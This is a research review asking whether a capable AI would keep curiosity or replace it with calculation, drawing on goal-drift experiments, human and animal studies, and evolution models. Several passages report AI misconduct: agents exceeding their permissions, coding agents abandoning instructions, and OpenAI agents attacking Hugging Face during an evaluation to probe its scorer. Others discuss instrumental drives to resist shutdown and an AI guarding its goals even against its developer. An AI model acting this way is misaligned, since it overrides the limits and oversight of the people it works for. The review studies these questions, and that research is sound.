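Arike and colleagues also tested for early signs of a means becoming an end, which they call intrinsification. The agent's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to make money to do so. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when it had to switch back to reducing emissions after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought enough low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of making money, and only occasionally failed to sell old holdings.

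Experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that the models that drifted were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, and had probably not come to value money as an end. Schmied and colleagues similarly found that language models repeated whichever action appeared most often in the context. When Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the money-making phase with filler of the same length, drift was usually much lower, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated. They call the evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

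*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using ten runs per test and clearer instructions. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Under less explicit instructions, even GPT-5 mini left some money in the wrong stocks, so some apparent drift may be uncertainty about what the instructions require.

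A system can also drift away from efficiency. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. In one condition, the instructions required fast code that reused an earlier login check, while comments in the code gave security reasons for checking again. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely did so. The agents were more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, which they had probably learned in training. If a model had similarly learned to value finding things out, it might also gradually stop following an instruction to be quick.

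These scores combine different failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes losing the goal from keeping the goal but losing track of what it refers to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) identifies compressing an agent's record to save space as another possible cause. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after receiving new intelligence.

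An agent can also overstep its instructions without giving up its goal. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), models that completed at least 90% of their tasks exceeded their permissions 43% to 61% of the time. Llama models did so less than 18% of the time but completed only 27% to 63% of the tasks, so their lower rate may be partly because they did less.

All these experiments gave instructions to models whose weights stayed fixed. They did not test whether further training changes what a model pursues without instructions, and none measured curiosity.

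### Paying for useless information

A test for terminal curiosity is to offer a system information that cannot affect any reward and see whether it will give something up to get it. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges $100 to say whether share prices will rise. Someone interested only in money should pay only if using the answer would bring in more than $100. If the person can't use the answer, paying anything for it shows that they value it for some other reason.

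People sometimes make sacrifices for information they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could accept pain to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early. They accepted even high pain in nearly half the trials, although the result was already settled and knowing it early changed nothing. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* describes similar experiments in which people gave up money or made a physical effort. Some animals also seek information that cannot improve their outcomes, and *To know or not to know?* contrasts this with foraging tasks in which information leads to more food.

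A positive result does not prove that curiosity is the reason. *Curiosity or savouring?* found that information-seeking depends on how good the news is likely to be as well as on how uncertain it is, so people may seek information partly to enjoy good news sooner. *Metacognition of curiosity* suggests that humans may have come to want useless information, through evolution or development, because information is generally useful, in which case human curiosity began as a means to other goals and became a goal in itself.

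Nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI system could give something up to get useless information, though such a study could easily have gone unnoticed. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a related test with useful information, in which solutions were planted where language-model agents would come across them. The agents consistently found the solutions but ignored them, and training on a narrow set of similar tasks made them ignore the solutions more. The questions that *What Makes a Question Curious?* counts as curiosity-oriented take a model little effort to ask, and users engage more after them, so a model trained on users' approval might ask such questions to gain approval.

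The research organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because the agents were trying to get a passing score, they may have sought this understanding only as a means to it, even though it looks like curiosity.

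A proper test for the delivery robot could use two screens at the depot, each taking one minute to view. One shows the result of a coin toss in another town, and the other stays blank. Engineers would first fix the robot's weights and turn off its random variation. A robot that pursues only short delivery times should use neither screen once it has had enough experience to learn that the coin toss never matters. If it keeps viewing the coin toss, does so less often as the required time increases, and ignores the blank screen, then its behaviour is directed partly at getting information.

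A language model would need a stricter version of the test. It has learned from text by people who are often curious, so its output could express eagerness to know the result simply by imitating theirs. To get the information, the model would have to give up something its training rewarded, such as points on a task. Researchers could then repeat the test on versions of the model saved at different points in training. If later versions identified the information as useless just as reliably but gave up less to get it, that would be direct evidence of terminal curiosity fading.

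## The argument that a capable AI would replace curiosity with calculation

An AI that accepted a lower score on its task to learn something useless would show that it values discovery for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, think that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would probably not do this. They expect it to investigate the world more thoroughly than people do, but only as far as the results justify the effort. They think it would either never have loved discovery or would probably have found a more efficient way to get the same benefits.

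### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He thinks people evolved a desire for new things to learn because it made our ancestors explore, and that we now value learning for its own sake. By contrast, an AI that cared only about making paperclips would at first put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would spend less time thinking and more time on production, always using the best method it had found so far. Yudkowsky cautions that boredom is only one way to balance exploring and exploiting, so the fact that every rational agent must strike that balance doesn't mean that every rational agent must sometimes get bored.

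In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023), Soares separates three things that people often confuse. Curiosity can be something we care about for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us, or a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. An AI with difficult goals needs the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it will care about curiosity. Soares compares this to survival, where, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An AI could work this out and avoid trucks without fearing death.

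The fullest version is *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would share human feelings and therefore treat us well. Their argument has four premises:

1. The useful work of curiosity is getting information whose worth an agent can estimate.
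2. An agent can do this work without a drive to discover things.
3. Limited resources favour the cheaper method, which for a very capable agent is calculation.
4. A capable agent can revise its own methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from these premises that an AI that doesn't already value discovery for its own sake will not choose to start. They also conclude, more cautiously, that an AI with a basic curiosity drive "might well choose to replace it" with a calculation. They call pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence but not a guaranteed one. They are more confident that AIs won't care about curiosity in its specifically human form.

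They also write that whatever leads AIs to investigate surprises will probably be neither human curiosity nor pure calculation. This is hard to reconcile with their view that calculation is the most likely outcome, unless the first claim is only about AIs that have not yet been able to redesign themselves. They accept that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

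### The cheesecake eater

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to maximize the number of cheesecakes it eats, weighted by how tasty they are. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. With a billion galaxies to use, it might spend its first million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice. Once further improvements become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

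Suppose each galaxy is worth 1 point with the best recipe the AI knows at the start. Without any search, its total is a billion points. If using up one galaxy on search makes the recipe better by a proportion $g$, the total is

$$(10^9-1)(1+g),$$

even if the cheesecakes eaten during the search count for nothing. This is more than a billion whenever $g$ is above about one part in a billion. A recipe that was 1% better would add about ten million points at a cost of one. Even a one-in-a-million chance of finding that recipe would be worth about ten points. The delivery robot needed at least four remaining deliveries to justify one trip through the tunnel, and the cheesecake eater has a vastly longer horizon.

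How long the AI should search depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. If using one galaxy for the search improves the recipe by 10%, a second by 1%, a third by 0.1% and so on, the AI should use eight galaxies for the search. If the $n$th galaxy improves it by $1/n$ per cent, the AI should use almost ten million. In both cases, about 99% or more of the galaxies go into making one recipe.

The switch from search to repetition can be sudden. The AI gets no extra points for variety, and an earlier discovery is worth more because more galaxies can benefit from it. A recipe that is one part in a million better is worth about 1,000 points at the start but only 500 once half the galaxies have been used, so it makes sense to do all the searching first. The AI keeps searching as long as it expects to gain more from using another galaxy for search than the one point that galaxy would otherwise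 yield. The expected gain may fall gradually from 1.01 to 0.99, but the AI stops searching altogether once it drops below 1. An observer would see a million years of invention followed by repetition, even though the AI's goal had never changed.

Yudkowsky's paperclip maker instead shifts gradually from searching to producing, probably because it can do both at once. If factories stand idle while it thinks, it loses production, and at some point adding more computers to the search helps very little. The cheesecake eater can keep its galaxies in reserve until it has finished searching. Its sudden switch also depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's stated assumptions that it has no built-in dislike of repetition and that a recipe's tastiness stays the same once it has been learned.

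### Estimating what a discovery is worth

Calculating the value of information seems to require a list of what one might find out and how it would help, but some valuable discoveries would never be on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. Someone who counted only foreseeable benefits would not have dug there.

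They reply that people can think of such examples because experience and evolution have given them a sense of which unexplained things tend to be worth a look. Most people would investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom and might glance at discoloured ground, but they wouldn't check each morning that their hands were still attached. An AI could sort cases this way deliberately. It could always investigate squawking, investigate discoloured ground only when that took little effort, and adjust this policy as results came in.

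Suppose the delivery robot has looked behind 200 unmarked gates, taking two minutes each time. Five gates led to shortcuts that each saved 300 minutes over the following months. The average saving is 7.5 minutes per gate, so the robot should look behind the next gate even if it has no idea what is there. If it has also inspected 200 stains on the road and learned nothing useful, it should look at stains only when it is waiting at a red light.

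This works less well when valuable surprises are very rare. Suppose one gate in 10,000 leads to something worth a million minutes. Looking behind a gate is then worth 100 minutes on average, but a robot that has checked 200 gates has a 98% chance of having found nothing. If it had found nothing and relied only on its own record, it would stop looking. A drive shaped by evolution or training over many more gates might keep it looking, which would be the better policy.

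Shared records could also solve this problem. A fleet of 500 robots that had each checked 200 gates would have found about ten of the big prizes. In a comment on Soares's essay, Gwern makes the related point that a population of machines could explore well without any curious members, because machines can copy what others have learned. Each could commit to one theory of the world and follow it to success or destruction, and the results would improve the shared model. But neither shared records nor generalisation can give a reliable estimate for a kind of surprise that has never happened to anyone.

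Exact calculation also soon becomes unmanageable as an agent plans further ahead, so a simple drive may serve a less capable agent better. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes work by Sorg and colleagues on agents with limited reasoning. Such an agent can do better at its task by pursuing a reward suited to its limitations than by pursuing the task reward directly.

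In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) had a computer search for rewards of this sort. It assembled small programs from up to seven building blocks, such as neural networks and memory buffers. Each program turned an agent's experience into a substitute reward, and a standard learning algorithm trained the agent on that reward alone. The computer then ranked the programs by how much of the original task reward their agents collected. To save time, it tested programs in easy environments first and dropped those that did poorly.

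The two best programs were curiosity rules that, as far as Alet and colleagues knew, nobody had proposed before. They matched or outperformed published human-designed rules on tasks that included navigating a grid and controlling simulated walking robots. Selecting programs only by task reward had therefore produced a drive. However, the researchers had designed the programs' building blocks to express curiosity bonuses, and the learning algorithm they used doesn't calculate the value of information. Their experiment shows that a drive can help a simple learner, but not that a more capable agent would need one.

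The evidence that a system can explore without a curiosity drive is better, though it comes from small tasks. Wang et al. and Duan et al. trained networks on bandit problems, and the networks learned to gather information without a curiosity bonus. Because information helped the networks earn more reward in both experiments, the results can't show whether the networks also came to value information for its own sake.

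Another commenter on Soares's essay accepts that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour by planning, but asks how an AI would become that capable. The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because they are an effective way for a system to improve its abilities through play. If so, an AI might need a curiosity drive while it is learning but not afterwards. Whether it kept the drive would depend on how it revised itself.

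### What a drive costs

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that an agent with finite resources can get more of whatever it wants by using them efficiently. Efficiency is therefore an instrumental goal for agents with very different final goals, and the argument doesn't assume that AIs would value it for its own sake. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises the broader theory of Steve Omohundro, who argued that, whatever its main goal, an efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this reasoning as the instrumental convergence thesis.

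A curiosity drive wastes resources when it leads an agent to investigate things that don't help with its other goals, such as the useless puzzle games that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. They add that poor answers often satisfy human curiosity. For a long time, people were happy to believe that lightning came from an angry Thor, while students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematics that explains it.

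Engineers see similar drawbacks in trained systems, and the robot in front of the noisy television is an extreme case. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) proposes avoiding them by requiring the curious policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy without curiosity.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a failure with a different drive, a signal that rewarded agents for relieving a built-in need, which they could do by themselves. In both tasks tested, agents ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving it was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. Agents did worse with the signal than without it, and adding a modest penalty for resetting the need fixed the problem. A curiosity bonus that an agent can trigger at will has the same weakness.

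These results show that drives can waste effort, but calculation can too. Suppose a drive sends the delivery robot down 100 side streets a month, at five minutes each, and 60 of these trips are useless, wasting 300 minutes. Even if the robot could always work out correctly which streets to skip, it would save time only if the calculation took less than three minutes per street. A very capable AI could probably calculate much faster than that, so the premise that calculation takes less effort becomes more plausible as AIs improve. A less capable system may still do better with a crude drive.

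### Whether an agent would keep its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their conclusion that an AI wouldn't acquire a love of discovery by describing one that only wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI considers redesigning itself to pursue happiness, and correctly predicts that it would then be happy and wouldn't want to change back. But it refuses because it also predicts that it would spend some resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. A person should likewise refuse a pill that would make them obsessed with cubes, no matter how strongly their future self would approve of having taken it.

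An AI that already investigates everything worth investigating would have a reason to refuse a pill that made it curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pill to a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and some people might stand in the car park opening and closing the door.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent will preserve its goal. Suppose the cube-maker produces 100 cubes a year. If it changed its goal, it would produce 70 cubes and 30 units of happiness, and the new goal would count each unit of happiness as ten cubes. Changing would lower its score from 100 to 70 by its present goal, but raise it to 370 by the new one. If the cube-maker didn't realise that a new goal would alter its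 later choices, it would expect 100 cubes either way and might change by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal.

Their theorem supports the claim that an AI wouldn't acquire curiosity, but it also counts against the claim that an AI would give curiosity up. An agent that values discovery for its own sake has the same reason to keep that value as the cube-maker has to keep valuing cubes. Greater efficiency would help it discover more, and would give it no reason to stop caring about discovery.

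Suppose an AI with a curiosity drive makes 90 cubes and 40 discoveries a year. If it replaced the drive with a calculation aimed only at cubes, it would make 100 cubes and 10 discoveries. An AI that valued only cubes should switch. But if it also valued each discovery as much as half a cube, it would score 110 with the drive and 105 without it, so it should keep the drive. Now suppose careful planning could produce 90 cubes and 60 discoveries, for a score of 120. The AI should then replace its drive with calculation. It would explore more than before and value discovery just as much.

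Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might prefer to stay curious. They write in the footnote that AIs face pressure to pursue information more efficiently if they don't otherwise prefer to do it "in an emotional way". They also distinguish a basic drive from the part of a mind that approves of it. A person can have a craving they would be glad to lose. Similarly, an AI might have an urge to explore that none of its values support, which would give it good reason to remove the urge. Saying that an AI "might well" replace curiosity with calculation seems about right for this case, but not for an AI that values discovery itself. Their argument can't establish which of these two kinds of AI is more likely to result from training.

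Goal preservation also has exceptions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) similarly argues that rationality may not benefit an agent if others treat it worse for being rational. By the same logic, an AI might keep a wasteful curiosity drive, or even adopt one, if people trusted curious AIs more.

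An AI could also lose its curiosity by mistake, even if it had every reason to keep it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) found that when agents that make imperfect decisions modify themselves, their alignment with their original goal can deteriorate exponentially, while agents with incomplete knowledge stay aligned. As an illustration, if each rewrite removed 1% of an AI's remaining concern for discovery, about 37% would be left after 100 rewrites.

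Experiments on trained systems provide some evidence about whether exploration needs a drive and what drawbacks a drive has, but almost none about whether an AI would revise its own drive. When a curiosity bonus fades or a language model's entropy collapses, the system has not examined its curiosity and decided to replace it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a system did this.

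### When there is always more to learn

The cheesecake eater stops exploring because its tastes stay the same and the improvements run out. Suppose instead that its tastes slowly change, so that its current recipe loses a millionth of its value with each galaxy consumed. One galaxy of search is enough to find a new best recipe. If the AI searches once every $m$ galaxies, its average loss per galaxy is

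$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m}{2\times 10^6},$$

where the first term is the cost of searching and the second is the cost of using an outdated recipe. The loss is smallest when $m$ is about 1,400. The AI should therefore search about 700,000 times before it runs out of galaxies, without ever needing a curiosity drive. Even so, it would spend less than 0.1% of its galaxies on search. Rivals that kept adapting could also make it worth returning to exploration.

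The cheesecake eater would look for new problem-solving methods only if it expected the improvement to its cheesecake to outweigh the time and resources the search would take. This would hold even if, as one commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* argues, there are always new methods to discover. An AI that valued knowledge for its own sake would have no such reason to stop. Everitt and colleagues mention a design for one, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which gets more utility from observations it had thought less probable.

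### Boredom in people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's account of human boredom in the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*. He observed that many people seem happy to succeed the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they do want novelty, such as a new car every year, he thinks they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it. Another commenter replied that most people's lives vary more than this suggests, and that they would find real repetition unbearable.

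If Hanson is right that many people also explore mainly to get other things, the paperclip maker is less alien than Yudkowsky suggests. His comment is therefore relevant to how much humanity would lose in a repetitive future. It doesn't contradict the premises about AI, and it somewhat supports the idea that a mind can function well without valuing novelty for its own sake.

The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* that advanced AIs will probably experience something like boredom. He defines boredom by its function, which is to alert an agent that its situation is unsatisfactory and push it to do something else. Without boredom, a learning agent might study the same fact over and over. Elpidorou also cites AI researchers who have argued that autonomous learners may need a boredom module.

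Elpidorou's view is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than it first appears. If an AI switches activities because it calculates that it will learn more from another one, Elpidorou could count that as boredom because it serves the same function, while Yudkowsky and Soares would say the AI achieves the same result without boredom. They disagree more about the consequences. Elpidorou notes that bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank, and he worries that bored machines could also be destructive. But an AI could stop an unproductive activity without the restlessness that drives people to do such things, so his definition alone doesn't support the worry. In *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that did experience boredom would not be bored by the same things as a human.

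Elon Musk raised a similar worry in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He suggested limiting how much intelligence goes into a self-driving car, because the car's AI might get bored. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the car would not get bored.

### The proposal of a maximally curious AI

Some people hope that AI will stay curious because they think its curiosity would protect us. Fortune (2023) reported in July that Musk claimed the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His new company, xAI, would aim to build an AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would want humanity to survive because we are interesting. He often compares Earth with Mars, which he calls boring because it is mostly rocks.

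Scott Alexander replied a few days later in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientific curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or keep half of humanity unhappy as a control group. It might need fewer resources to study simulations than living people. Once it had learned enough about human flourishing, it might move on to something else, as scientists do after studying a colony of happy rats.

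In the 2026 interview, Patel also asked Musk whether humans, who may be more interesting than rocks, are more interesting than anything else an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He added that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties.

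Musk's answer has some force, because if each extra robot teaches the AI less than the one before, a unique civilisation could be worth more to it than the few robots it would gain. But Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't simply make the robots different from one another. He also points out that where humanity will go is easiest to predict if it goes nowhere. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any set of values, humans would not be the most fascinating minds an AI could study. Musk's case holds only if the AI would learn more from living, free people than from anything else it could do with the resources they use, including recording or simulating them.

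Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, which many goals can produce. An AI might explore jungles and distant moons in training because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach perfect knowledge by emptying the solar system of atoms. An AI that equated interest with complexity might prefer random noise to people, much as agents rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a noisy television.

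In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that xAI has already had this problem. After the company told its Grok model not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that an AI's behaviour can stray far from what its developers intended, but it doesn't show whether Grok has lasting goals or what they are.

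If training gave an AI only an urge to explore, the AI might replace that urge with a calculation that served its other goals. If xAI managed to make discovery the AI's own goal, the AI would have good reason to protect that goal from change, even by xAI. Alexander therefore prefers an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be maximally curious, and could tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.

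## Selection among many systems: evolution, childhood and competition

An AI may have good reason to protect its love of discovery and still leave few successors. Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots. Half of them spend some of their time trying new streets, and the company shares every shortcut they find with the whole fleet. Since all the robots benefit from the shortcuts, the explorers always make 10% fewer deliveries than the others. Each month, the company replaces the fleet with new copies of both types, in proportion to the deliveries each type made. Explorers make up 26% of the fleet after ten months and only 4% after 30, although no robot has changed its driving or its goals. If the shortcuts were worth more to the company than the lost deliveries, the fleet has narrowed in a way that leaves the company worse off.

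### How inborn settings replace learned ones

Evolution can reduce learning in a similar way, as Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. In their simulation, each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the roughly one million possible arrangements is useful. A separate gene controls each connection and comes in three forms: 1 includes the connection, 0 omits it, and ? lets the organism switch it on or off during its life. The organism tries random switch settings and stops if it finds the useful arrangement, which it can recognise. Its offspring inherit its genes, including the question marks, but nothing it learned.

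The simulation had 1,000 organisms, each with up to 1,000 trials. At the start, each gene had a 50% chance of being a question mark and a 25% chance of being each of the fixed forms. An organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its fitness,

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,n}{1000},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials it had left when it found the useful arrangement. An organism that never finds it has a fitness of 1, and one born with it has a fitness of 20.

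A single wrong fixed gene makes success impossible, however long the organism tries. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no wrong genes. The fitness of such an organism depends on how much it still has to learn:

| Genes left to learning | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.87 |
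| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | no trial needed | 20.00 |

Organisms born with more of the right settings find the answer sooner and leave more offspring, so fixed genes replace question marks over the generations and the population spends fewer trials on learning. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896.

Without learning, evolution never solved the problem, because all 20 genes had to be right at once and mating usually broke up a successful set. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning helps by making part of the set valuable, when it would otherwise be useless.

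Many question marks remained at the end, and the table shows why. Going from ten question marks to nine raises average fitness by 48%, but going from one to none raises it by only 0.2%. Hinton and Nowlan explain that a few trials are nearly always enough to set a few switches, so there is little pressure to fix them genetically. Inman Harvey argued in 1993 that chance also played a large part. The simulation had no mutation, so if the last copy of a correct fixed gene disappeared from the population by chance, it could not come back.

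In the simulation, the useful arrangement never changes and an organism that explores longer leaves fewer offspring, so the decline in learning is efficient. If the useful arrangement changed, an organism with 20 fixed genes could never find the new one, while one with five question marks could adapt to a change in those five connections. Hinton and Nowlan treat unpredictability as a separate reason for learning to persist. They also call their example extreme, since the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would have trouble finding the answer without learning.

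### Childhood as a time to explore

Chickens live in a fairly predictable world, hatch with narrow but well-developed abilities, and mature quickly. Humans depend on learning for much longer. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until at least 15.

The psychologist Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that childhood, though it demands a lot from adults, divides exploring and exploiting between two stages of life. Children can explore because adults feed and protect them, and they use what they have learned when they grow up. It makes sense to explore first because children know the least and have the most time left to benefit from knowing more. Honeybees instead divide the work between individuals, with some scouting and others collecting food. An advantage of childhood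 is that the same person explores and benefits, and most of the adults who help are relatives.

Experiments in Gopnik's laboratory suggest that children keep exploring where adults stop too soon. In one, participants chose which blocks to put on a machine. Each block brought a reward or a penalty depending on two features, so black striped blocks might bring a penalty while black spotted ones were safe. After one penalty, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never found out that some were safe. The robot that gave up on the canal road after one wet morning made the same mistake. Preschool children kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

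Emily Liquin and Gopnik reported similar experiments in 2022. Children explored more than adults, even though both groups expected exploring to lead to losses. When adults saw the kind of evidence that children had gathered, they learned as children did, so the difference in learning came mainly from what each group had tried.

*The elaboration of exploratory play* (Pelz and Kidd, 2020) appears to show the opposite trend. Pelz and Kidd gave 105 children, aged 22 months to 12 years, a touchscreen game with no points or set goals, in which they could prepare food and feed it to monsters. For the first five minutes of play, they counted how many new objects each child found per touch and measured how far a compression program could shrink the list of the child's actions. A repetitive list such as ABCABCABC shrinks more than a varied list of the same length.

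Older children made more discoveries per touch and repeated themselves less. Pelz and Kidd conclude that exploration becomes broader and more efficient during childhood, which casts doubt on a steady decline from curious infants to less curious adults. But children of the same age differed widely. Age explained less than 5% of the variation in discoveries per touch and about 14% of the variation in how complex the play was. Older children may also have done better because they had better working memory or more practice with touchscreens.

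The two sets of results are compatible if willingness to give up reward for information differs from skill at finding it. Participants could lose some reward by exploring in the block experiment, but not in the monster game. Young children could therefore be more willing to risk losing reward and still be worse at searching systematically. The comparison groups also differ, since Gopnik's block experiment compared children with adults, while nobody in the monster game was older than 12.

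Later work supports a distinction of this kind. In 2023, Anna Giron and colleagues studied 281 people aged 5 to 55 and found that the randomness of their choices changed with age, as did their attraction to uncertain options and their tendency to generalise from one result to others. Most of the change happened in childhood, and it levelled off in adulthood. Children get better at exploring even as they become less willing to give up rewards for it, so human development isn't a simple model for an AI that starts out curious and becomes efficient.

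Gopnik's account depends on the world changing enough between generations to make fresh learning useful, but slowly enough for childhood lessons to remain useful in adulthood. Her grandchildren, for example, assume that computers work by touch and voice, whereas she still thinks of a keyboard as standard. Each generation of children can learn what is normal now without having to unlearn what was normal before. Parents and other carers bear most of the burden of supporting this learning.

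### Machines that can skip childhood

A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't copy an adult cat's brain. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that robots don't have this problem. Engineers can train one robot cat and copy its weights into every new body. If it learned during training to cope with slightly different bodies, each copy needs only seconds or minutes to adjust. On this view, one expensive period of exploration can serve every later copy. Machines may also be able to learn from other people's exploration, including the many videos of people attempting foolish stunts.

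Copying could also let a population explore without any curious members, as in Gwern's idea of robots that each commit to one theory of the world. After a late first trip through a tunnel, the robot in the earlier example gave the tunnel a 5% probability of being good, too low to justify another trip. In a fleet of 500 robots with the same evidence, 25 could act as if the tunnel were certainly good and take it, while the other 475 act as if it were certainly bad and take the main road.

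By the end of the morning, the results would almost certainly show whether the tunnel was good, because about 22 or 23 of the 25 robots would arrive on time if it were, compared with about five if it were bad. The fleet would lose an average of nine on-time deliveries to the test. A good tunnel would add 150 on-time deliveries every morning once the whole fleet used it, so even a 5% chance of finding one is worth an average of 7.5 a morning. The expected gain would exceed the loss within two mornings, even though no robot had any interest in information.

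A robot that commits to a route can also find better routes that random variation would miss. If a better route requires ten unusual turns and a robot makes each one with a probability of 1%, it will complete the route about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A robot that acts as if the route is best will make all ten turns on its first trip.

The 475 robots on the main road have not narrowed, because they can start using the tunnel as soon as the others discover it is good. If the robots stopped sharing results, the same behaviour could be narrowing. We therefore have to look for narrowing in the whole group that shares results. Efficiency in each member is harmless only if the members differ in what they try. If all 500 robots had the same weights and acted on the same theory, they would learn little more about other roads than one robot would.

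Gwern presents this as a possibility, not an experimental result. Copying also works best when the world changes slowly, or only in ways the copies have learned to handle. A company that kept copying one trained robot could copy its outdated assumptions too, and would have to pay for more training to correct them. The company bears the cost of exploration, including the loss of any robot destroyed by acting on its theory.

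### Why organisations exploit too much

A company can gradually stop exploring even if its managers value new ideas. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) argues that this happens because the benefits of exploration usually come later, are less certain and arise further from the people who did it. A small improvement to an existing product brings quick and clear results, while basic research may help another department ten years later. An organisation that learns from its results therefore improves faster at exploiting what it already knows than at exploring.

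Practice strengthens the effect. Suppose a firm's old method would earn 10 per job with perfect skill, but the firm has only 80% of that skill and earns 8. A new method would earn 15 with perfect skill, but the firm has only 40% and would earn 6. Each use of a method closes a tenth of the remaining gap in skill. The new method would become the better choice after three jobs, but a firm that looks only at the next job will never try it. After 20 more jobs with the old method, the firm earns 9.76 per job, so switching would lower its earnings on the next job by 3.76 instead of 2. A language model loses variety through a similar loop.

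March also built a model in which an organisation loses useful differences of opinion. Its 50 members start with a random belief, or none, about each of 30 facts about the world. The organisation has an official view on each fact, which starts out neutral. In each round, members may adopt the official view where theirs differs, and the official view moves towards the majority opinion among members who are right about more of the facts than the official views are. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false.

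The organisation ends up knowing more when its members adopt the official view slowly. It does best when it also updates that view quickly from their beliefs. For example, suppose one member correctly disagrees with the official view. If members have a 10% chance of conforming in each round, this one has a 59% chance of still disagreeing after five rounds. If the chance of conforming is 90%, that figure falls to 0.001%, and the organisation may lose the correct belief before learning from it.

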